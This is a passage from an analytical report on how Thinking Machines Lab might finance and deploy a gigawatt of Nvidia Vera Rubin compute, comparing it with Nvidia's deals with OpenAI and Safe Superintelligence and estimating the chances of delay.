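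Both contracts show that established providers are willing to take the lab as a customer. But the contracts are probably separate from the Nvidia partnership, because both are for Blackwell chips and neither provider mentioned Vera Rubin or the gigawatt.

### Renting from a provider that borrows

Renting at a much larger scale would work in roughly this way:

1. The lab signs a contract for several years and promises to pay for the capacity whether or not it uses it.
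2. The provider shows the contract to lenders, who treat the promised rent as the source of repayment.
3. The provider uses the loans and some of its own money to buy the racks, and installs them in a data center that it owns or leases.
4. The lab starts paying when the racks are running.

The provider and its lenders put up the tens of billions of dollars, and the lab pays out of later funding and revenue. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) is consistent with this kind of arrangement, since it describes the lab as having "committed to use" a gigawatt rather than to buy one.

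Other companies have signed contracts of a suitable size, but they are financially stronger than the lab. Jane Street agreed to pay Crusoe about $13 billion over five years, according to a Bloomberg report cited in ServerNews' *Crusoe заключила крупнейшую за свою историю облачную сделку с Jane Street* (2026). That comes to $2.6 billion a year, which would rent between 130 and 260 megawatts at the long-contract rates. Meta's agreements with Crusoe cover about 1.6 gigawatts, more than the lab's whole plan. Meta and Jane Street can pay from existing profits, so a lender can be fairly confident of being repaid. The lab would have to pay mostly with investors' money for some years.

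A provider can protect itself by asking for a deposit or payment in advance, or by charging more. It can also add capacity in stages and stop if the lab falls behind. The current chip shortage helps the lab by reducing the provider's risk. If the lab stopped paying in 2027, the provider could probably rent the racks to someone else at a good price. That protection would disappear if demand for AI computing fell, which is also when the lab would be most likely to have trouble paying.

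Providers themselves have limited money. Crusoe recently raised $3.9 billion at a valuation of $30.9 billion, according to ServerNews. The amount raised is less than a tenth of the cost of a gigawatt site, and a neocloud like Crusoe would have to borrow most of the rest. Google, Microsoft and the other large cloud companies could pay for much more from their own income, but they have many other uses for the chips.

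### Leasing a site

The lab could also finance the building separately from the computers. An investor pays for the land, power supply, cooling and shell, and a tenant leases the finished site for perhaps 15 years. The tenant installs racks that it has bought, borrowed against or rented. Pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and infrastructure investors like such leases because the buildings last and the rent is predictable. Anthropic's arrangement with Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, for example, uses outside investors to finance AI sites.

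An investor who spent $15 billion on a one-gigawatt site would need to charge about $1.75 billion a year in rent for 15 years to earn 8% a year. Renting would save the lab a lot of money up front, but the site accounts for less than a third of the total cost. The lab or someone else would still have to find $35 billion or more for the equipment.

The length of the lease is a problem for a young company. The lab was less than two years old in December 2026, and it would be promising rent until the early 2040s. An investor would want a tenant with a long record of paying its debts, or a guarantee from a company with such a record. The investor might prefer to lease the site to a cloud provider, which would then rent computing to the lab on a shorter contract.

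### Borrowing against the chips

A company that buys racks can use them as collateral, which the lender can take and sell if the borrower stops paying. Usually a separate company, set up only for this purpose, owns the racks and owes the debt. The lender then has a claim on the racks and the rent they earn, but not on the parent company's other assets.

Suppose such a company bought $35 billion of equipment and a lender advanced 80% of the price, or $28 billion. The owners would contribute the other $7 billion, about as much as the lab will have raised in total if its new round closes at $5 billion. Repaying the loan in equal installments over five years at 8% would take about $7 billion a year. A lender would not expect the lab to pay that from revenue of a few hundred million dollars, so it would want other customers to rent some of the racks or a financially stronger company to guarantee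 the debt.

The collateral also loses value quickly. After two years the borrower would still owe about $18 billion. If newer chips had halved the racks' resale price by then, the racks would be worth $17.5 billion, slightly less than the debt. Lenders can reduce this risk by lending a smaller share of the price or requiring faster repayment, but either would make the plan harder for the lab to afford.

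### Guarantees from Nvidia

Nvidia could make any of these routes easier by promising to pay if the lab did not. The landlord or lender would then judge the deal mainly on Nvidia's finances, which are among the strongest of any company. A lender would charge less interest, and a landlord might accept a tenant it would otherwise turn away. If the guarantee lowered the rate on $50 billion of debt by three percentage points, it would save $1.5 billion in interest in the first year.

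Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's Ohio campus came with a guarantee from Nvidia, which sets a precedent. Neither company has announced a guarantee for Thinking Machines Lab.

A guarantee costs Nvidia nothing unless the customer stops paying. But a lab is most likely to default when demand for AI has fallen, and Nvidia's own sales would then be falling too. If Nvidia had guaranteed the debts of many customers, it could have to pay for several of them in the same year.

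### Whether Nvidia is paying for its own sales

All of Nvidia's help would be a form of supplier financing, in which a seller funds its customer by buying the customer's shares, lending it money or guaranteeing its debts. The Next Web criticizes this under the heading "Nvidia is buying its own demand". Nvidia gives the lab money, the lab spends it on buying or renting Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records a sale. Investors may then believe that demand for the chips is stronger than it is. Forkast instead objects that Nvidia is becoming the "capital allocator" that determines which AI labs survive and on what terms.

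Nvidia has backed other companies this way. It took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, a lab that has no product and is run by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. The lab said the money would let it increase its computing tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). *Nscale closed a $3.36B pre-IPO round led by Third Point* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia had also committed $1 billion to the London neocloud Nscale, on top of the $3.36 billion that Nscale raised in September.

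Defenders of these deals can argue that Nvidia's stake is small compared with what the customer will spend, so most of the money for the chips must come from elsewhere. They can add that Nvidia already has more orders than it can fill, so it does not need to pay anyone to buy its products. Nvidia presents its support for the lab as backing for American developers of open AI models.

The first reply depends on what the stake is compared with. The table uses the $2.5–3 billion that Nvidia would reportedly contribute to the new round and leaves out the March investment, whose size is unknown.

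| Compared with | Amount | Nvidia's money as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for the whole gigawatt | $35 billion | 7–9% |
| Nvidia's gross profit on that equipment, at a 75% margin | $26 billion | 10–11% |
| One year's cost of the whole gigawatt | $8.4 billion | 30–36% |
| One year's cost of the first 250 megawatts | $2.1 billion | 119–143% |
| The funding round itself | $5–6 billion | About half |

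The reply is therefore right about the plan as a whole, because Nvidia would supply less than a tenth of the equipment's price and other investors, lenders or customers would have to supply the rest. But Nvidia's money could pay for a large part of the lab's computing in the first year or two. If the lab deployed 250 megawatts and then stopped, critics could fairly say that Nvidia had paid for much of the first year's use.

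The investment could still have a considerable influence on sales despite the low percentage. At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia would recover $3 billion by selling $4 billion of equipment, or about 115 megawatts' worth, and it would still own the shares. An investment can therefore be a very good deal for Nvidia even if the lab never gets near a gigawatt. This one may also have discouraged the lab from choosing AMD's chips.

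The second reply is stronger, at least during the shortage, which Nvidia expects to last until around January 2028 or later. If the lab did not take the racks, another customer probably would, so the investment does little to increase Nvidia's total sales. It mainly affects who gets the chips, which is closer to Forkast's complaint. The lab's purchases would also be modest for Nvidia, whose revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. At that rate, $35 billion of equipment is about four weeks of sales.

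However, the shortage is not fully independent evidence of demand, because Nvidia has also funded some of the customers competing for chips. A single $3 billion stake has little effect on demand in a market this large, but Nvidia's investments in many labs and neoclouds, its guarantees and its much larger plans with OpenAI could together have a considerable effect. If customers without Nvidia funding still want all the chips it can make once supply catches up, the critics will have been wrong about the effect on sales.

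Regulators worry more about how the financing connects companies than about any single deal. In late November 2026, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was more likely to spread, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

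The lab is exposed to this in two ways. It depends on investors to pay its rent, and its providers depend on lenders to buy the racks. If lenders became more cautious, they would probably still finance data centers for Meta or Google but ask for much more security from a provider whose tenant had only a few hundred million dollars of revenue. The lab might then need a guarantee from Nvidia to get much capacity, which would leave Nvidia with more of the risk on its own sales.

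## How firm the commitment is, and whether early 2027 is realistic

Thinking Machines Lab will probably have its first Vera Rubin racks running in the first half of 2027, especially if it rents them. A full gigawatt by then is close to impossible, and the companies never promised it. Nvidia began selling the racks in volume in the second half of 2026, so a chip shortage is unlikely to stop a small first phase. The rest of the gigawatt is much less certain, because the lab has no known site and lacks the money for anything beyond that phase.

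In September 2025, Nvidia announced a larger plan with OpenAI in similar terms. Within about five months, the two companies had replaced it with a smaller investment and half the capacity.

### Two readings of the date

The announcement's wording supports a start in early 2027, but not a full gigawatt by then. NVIDIA and the lab gave the amount in one sentence and the date in another. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines partners with Nvidia*, likewise wrote that the companies were aiming "to begin early next year".

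A full gigawatt by early 2027 is also implausible because of its scale. A gigawatt needs about 3,190 racks in the middle case, or $40 billion of equipment by Nvidia's estimate. That is twice the value of the Vera Rubin systems Nvidia sold to all its customers in the quarter to October 2026. The lab would also need a finished one-gigawatt site, or several smaller ones, and one-gigawatt sites have taken at least a year to build.

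The early 2027 start date is easy to meet. A single rack in a cloud provider's data hall would arguably count as deployment, so meeting the date would be little evidence that the full gigawatt will follow. The size of the first phase will be better evidence.

### What a phased deployment would need

The table assumes, only as an illustration, that the lab brings 100 megawatts into use in the first half of 2027 and adds 300 megawatts in each of the following three years. It uses the middle case at MaxP, Nvidia's August 2026 cost estimates, and the rents in long contracts.

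| Period | Power added | GPUs added | Racks added | Nvidia's equipment | Whole site, with equipment | Yearly rent on all capacity so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2027 | 100 MW | 23,000 | 319 | $4 billion | $6 billion | $1–2 billion |
| To mid-2028 | 300 MW | 69,000 | 957 | $12 billion | $18 billion | $4–8 billion |
| To mid-2029 | 300 MW | 69,000 | 957 | $12 billion | $18 billion | $7–14 billion |
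| To mid-2030 | 300 MW | 69,000 | 957 | $12 billion | $18 billion | $10–20 billion |
| Total | 1,000 MW | 230,000 | 3,190 | $40 billion | $60 billion | |

The lab would pay the equipment or site cost if it were the owner, or rent if it were a tenant, but not both. If it added the last 900 megawatts in two years instead of three, it would finish in mid-2029, and someone would have to buy $18 billion of equipment a year.

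The first phase would be smaller than the 140-megawatt Noetra project in Japan. At the density James reported for Noetra, the first phase would hold about 19,600 GPUs instead of 23,000.

The $5 billion funding round under negotiation would cover the first phase's rent for a few years, but rent on the 400 megawatts in use after the second phase would exhaust that money in 7 to 15 months. By mid-2028 the lab would need far more revenue, another large funding round, or a backer willing to guarantee its payments. If the plan stalls for lack of money, it will probably be around then.

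A slow schedule creates another problem, because Nvidia releases new chips every year. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reported that Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its next generation, Feynman, in 2028. In the example, the lab would install 600 of its 1,000 megawatts after mid-2028. By then it would have good reason to ask for the newer chips, and Nvidia would probably be willing to sell them. The lab could then reach a gigawatt of Nvidia systems with only part of it being Vera Rubin.

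### When Vera Rubin began shipping

Early Vera Rubin racks were working by the summer of 2026. *Computing architecture redefined* (Albertson, 2026) reported that CoreWeave and Nvidia had validated the NVL72 by the end of June. In July, *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (Roach, 2026) described a rack running OpenAI's workloads at an Nvidia lab. *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that CoreWeave was offering the racks to its cloud customers by October 1.

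Large sales of Vera Rubin systems began in Nvidia's quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Shilov put Vera Rubin's revenue in that quarter at $20 billion, a record for a new Nvidia product. That was about 19% of Nvidia's reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion, so most of its sales were still of older systems.

According to Kerravala, the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin racks into production use in about a month, half the time they needed for Grace Blackwell. At that pace, a rack that reaches the lab in January or February 2027 could be in use by March.

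At Nvidia's estimate of $40 billion per gigawatt, $20 billion pays for half a gigawatt, or about 115,000 GPUs. At the low estimate of $29 billion, it pays for about 0.7 gigawatts, or about 160,000 GPUs. In its first quarter of large sales, Nvidia therefore delivered 50% to 70% of what the lab plans to deploy over several years.

### The lab's share of supply in 2027

Nvidia expects much higher sales in 2027. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) reported a forecast of nearly $130 billion in total revenue for the quarter ending in January. According to Kerravala, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028, which roughly matches calendar 2027, from 70% to about 75%. Kress said Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

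These forecasts allow a rough estimate of how much Vera Rubin equipment Nvidia could deliver in the year:

1. Revenue in the last three quarters of fiscal 2027 comes to about $342 billion, counting the forecast for the final one. If the first quarter brought in about $80 billion, the year's total is $422 billion.
2. Growth of 75% would raise this to about $740 billion in fiscal 2028.
3. If data centers again account for 93% of revenue, they would bring in about $690 billion.
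4. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that would buy about 17 gigawatts of Vera Rubin if Nvidia sold nothing else to data centers, or 8.6 gigawatts if Vera Rubin made up half of the sales.

The table shows what share of a year's supply the lab would take. In the phased example, the lab would install about 250 megawatts during 2027, made up of the first 100 megawatts and half of the next 300.

| Assumption about Vera Rubin sales | Supply in a year | Share for 250 MW | Share for a full gigawatt |
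|---|---|---|---|
| Sales stay at the first quarter's level | 2 GW | 12.5% | 50% |
| Half of data center sales in fiscal 2028 | 8.6 GW | 3% | 12% |
| All data center sales in fiscal 2028 | 17 GW | 1.5% | 6% |

The middle row is the most reasonable of the three. Nvidia could easily supply 3% of a year's output to a company it partly owns. Even 12% would be possible, but other customers would have to wait longer.

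Many of those customers are larger than the lab. OpenAI plans to use several gigawatts, as described below. In a press release on its work with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, NVIDIA mentions gigawatt-scale sites built on Vera Rubin. CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle buy racks to rent out. Safe Superintelligence and Noetra have agreements for Vera Rubin systems.

A lab that rents does not need its own place in this queue, since it can use racks its provider has already ordered. This helps when a deployment is due within months. Nvidia has to order chips, memory and other parts more than a year ahead, according to *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025). For racks due in early 2027, it would have had to order some of the parts before it announced the partnership.

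### The reported delay affects a different rack

In July 2026, reports circulated that Nvidia's Kyber racks would slip from 2027 to 2028. Kyber is a later, denser rack design than the NVL72. Its full name, Kyber NVL144, is easy to confuse with Vera Rubin NVL144, Nvidia's earlier name for the NVL72. Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin that month but did not address the Kyber rumor, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026).

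A Kyber delay would not affect a deployment of NVL72 racks in early 2027. It could affect later phases if the lab hoped to use Kyber for them, although the lab could buy or rent more NVL72 racks instead.

### What happened to Nvidia's plan with OpenAI

The closest precedent for the lab's announcement is the letter of intent that Nvidia and OpenAI announced on September 22, 2025. A letter of intent records what two companies hope to agree on, usually without binding them to it. According to Nvidia, OpenAI would deploy at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as each gigawatt came into use. The first gigawatt, on Vera Rubin, was due in the second half of 2026. The companies expected to settle the details "in the coming weeks".

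They had still not done so on December 2, when Kress told an investor conference, "We still haven't completed a definitive agreement." According to Roytburg, she also said that Nvidia's forecast of about $500 billion in Blackwell and Vera Rubin demand for 2025 and 2026 did not include the ten gigawatts the company had publicly announced.

At the end of January 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI had stalled. Huang then told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" and that Nvidia would invest one step at a time. When asked whether the first gigawatt was on schedule, he said that was up to OpenAI (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026, *Pledge to invest $100 billion in OpenAI was ‘never a commitment’*).

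The replacement came on February 27, when OpenAI announced in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that Nvidia would invest $30 billion as part of a $110 billion funding round. OpenAI also said it would use 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity and 2 gigawatts of training capacity on Vera Rubin. On March 4 Huang said a $100 billion investment was "probably not in the cards" because OpenAI might soon go public, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Huang Rules Out $100 Billion OpenAI Investment* (2026). Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab announced their own partnership six days later.

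OpenAI's plans for Nvidia systems later grew again, to about 12 gigawatts, and Nvidia guaranteed part of them, so the original plan did lead to a great deal of business. But Nvidia invested less than a third of the maximum it had announced, and the date for the first gigawatt looks doubtful. By October 25, 2026, Nvidia had sold only about 0.5 to 0.7 gigawatts of Vera Rubin to all its customers, so OpenAI could not yet have had a full gigawatt. To get one by the end of the year, it would need a large share of everything Nvidia shipped in November and December.

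### How the lab's announcement compares

Nvidia used different terms again in July 2026, when it announced a partnership with Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's lab.

| | OpenAI, September 2025 | Thinking Machines Lab, March 2026 | Safe Superintelligence, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Letter of intent | Multi-year strategic partnership | Long-term partnership |
| Amount of computing | At least 10 gigawatts | At least 1 gigawatt | About ten times what the lab had |
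| Date | First gigawatt in the second half of 2026 | Deployment "targeted for" early 2027 | None in the announcement; the lab has said 12 months |
| Nvidia's investment | Up to $100 billion, as each gigawatt came into use | Already made; amount not published | Already made; amount not published |

Safe Superintelligence did not say it would deploy anything. NVIDIA (2026) wrote that the investment and "access to" Vera Rubin would let the lab increase its computing by an order of magnitude. Outsiders can't work out how many chips that means because the lab has not published how much computing it had before.

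The size of Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence comes only from press reports. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) puts it at $5 billion, while SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of "multiple billions". At $40 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion would buy the equipment for about 125 megawatts.

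Thinking Machines Lab's announcement is more specific than Safe Superintelligence's, since it gives an amount and a date that outsiders can check. It also looks firmer than OpenAI's letter of intent in some respects. The lab and Nvidia did not call it a letter of intent or say they still had to finalize the details. Wilson Sonsini advised the lab on both the partnership and the investment, and one gigawatt is a tenth of what OpenAI planned.

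Other differences make the lab's commitment look less firm than OpenAI's. OpenAI would have received more of Nvidia's money with each gigawatt, which gave it a reason to keep building. Thinking Machines Lab already has Nvidia's March investment, and neither company has disclosed a reward for reaching the full gigawatt or a penalty for falling short. OpenAI's plan changed within months even though it had far more revenue than the lab.

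The partnership is therefore probably a serious agreement to work toward a gigawatt, with a firm order for at most part of it. The companies may have signed a binding contract for the whole amount, but then they would probably have used a word such as "order" or "purchase", which would have impressed investors in both companies.

### What has changed since March

A third of the lab's team had left by November, as Стаценко reported, but it is unclear how many of them left after March. Nvidia knew about the three co-founders' departures when it invested, and the lab has kept releasing models since.

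Staff departures could still slow the deployment. Running a training job on tens of thousands of GPUs takes specialized engineers, and the lab needs them before the racks arrive. If the lab rents its computing, the provider can supply people to maintain the hardware but not to design the training. Investors may also hesitate to pay for computing at a company that keeps losing researchers.

At Nvidia, Huang's resignation became public on November 12. He had been the public face of the partnership. He appears with Murati in the photograph on Thinking Machines Lab's announcement, and she thanked him by name in a post reproduced by ANI. The board's stated reason did not involve Nvidia's customers or investments. The board has said it doesn't intend to bring him back, and it has begun looking for a successor, according to 东方财富网.

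His departure matters most if the partnership is only loosely binding. A new chief executive would have to honor a signed contract but could let an informal understanding lapse, and might be more skeptical of funding AI labs. There is little sign of change so far. Kress told investors that Nvidia's commitment to customers would stay the same, and she knows these arrangements well from her years as finance chief. The first racks are due soon, so a new chief executive may not arrive in time to affect them.

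Neither company appears to have published an update on the deployment between March and early December 2026. The lab's contracts with Google Cloud and Crusoe are for older chips. Companies often stay quiet about data centers until construction is well under way, so the silence is only weak evidence of trouble. It is stronger evidence against a large first phase than against a small one, because 100 megawatts of new capacity in early 2027 would already need a building, a power supply and several hundred racks on order.

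### The chances of a delay

The case for an on-time start is that Nvidia is shipping the racks, cloud companies can put them into service within about a month, and the lab already rents from a provider that has them. Nvidia owns part of the lab and would be embarrassed if the lab missed an easy target. The lab also needs newer hardware to keep up with competitors.

The case for a delay rests mostly on data centers, power and financing rather than chips. Roytburg reported that Nvidia has warned investors that a lack of "data center capacity, energy, and capital" could delay or shrink customers' deployments. Thinking Machines Lab has not shown publicly that it has secured any of the three for this project. The chip shortage could add to the problem if providers reserve their first racks for customers who can pay more or commit for longer.

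These are rough judgments and not the result of a calculation:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| The lab uses some Vera Rubin racks by the end of June 2027 | About 80% |
| It has 100 megawatts of them by then | About 25% |
| It has a full gigawatt by then | Under 1% |
| It has a full gigawatt of Nvidia systems, of any generation, by mid-2030 | About 35% |

The last estimate depends mainly on whether the lab's business grows enough to pay the rent, because three and a half years is enough time to build the sites.

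### Signs of progress to look for

| Sign | Where it might appear | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A named site | A company announcement, a planning application or an air-quality permit | Whether the building exists yet. Bare land would point to 2028 or later for that site. |
| A lease or rental contract | The landlord's or cloud provider's announcements | Who owns the racks, and how long the lab has promised to pay |
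| A power contract | A utility's or state regulator's records | The site's size in megawatts, and when the power arrives |
| A debt deal | Reports from lenders or the financial press | How much hardware someone is buying. About $4 billion of equipment would suggest 100 megawatts. |
| A filing | Securities regulators | New investment in the lab, or a guarantee by Nvidia |

A power contract or a debt deal would be the strongest evidence, because both usually involve large payments that are hard to cancel. A site announcement without either would be much weaker evidence. If the lab rents from several providers, though, some of these contracts and announcements may never name it, since a provider can lease the building, buy the power and borrow the money itself.

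The lab is private and does not publish quarterly accounts. If it sells shares privately, it may soon afterward file a short notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission, as US companies often do, showing how much it has raised. Nvidia's annual report for the year ending in January 2027 should appear around the time the deployment is due to start. It may disclose new guarantees and investments, although Nvidia could combine the lab's figures with those of other companies.
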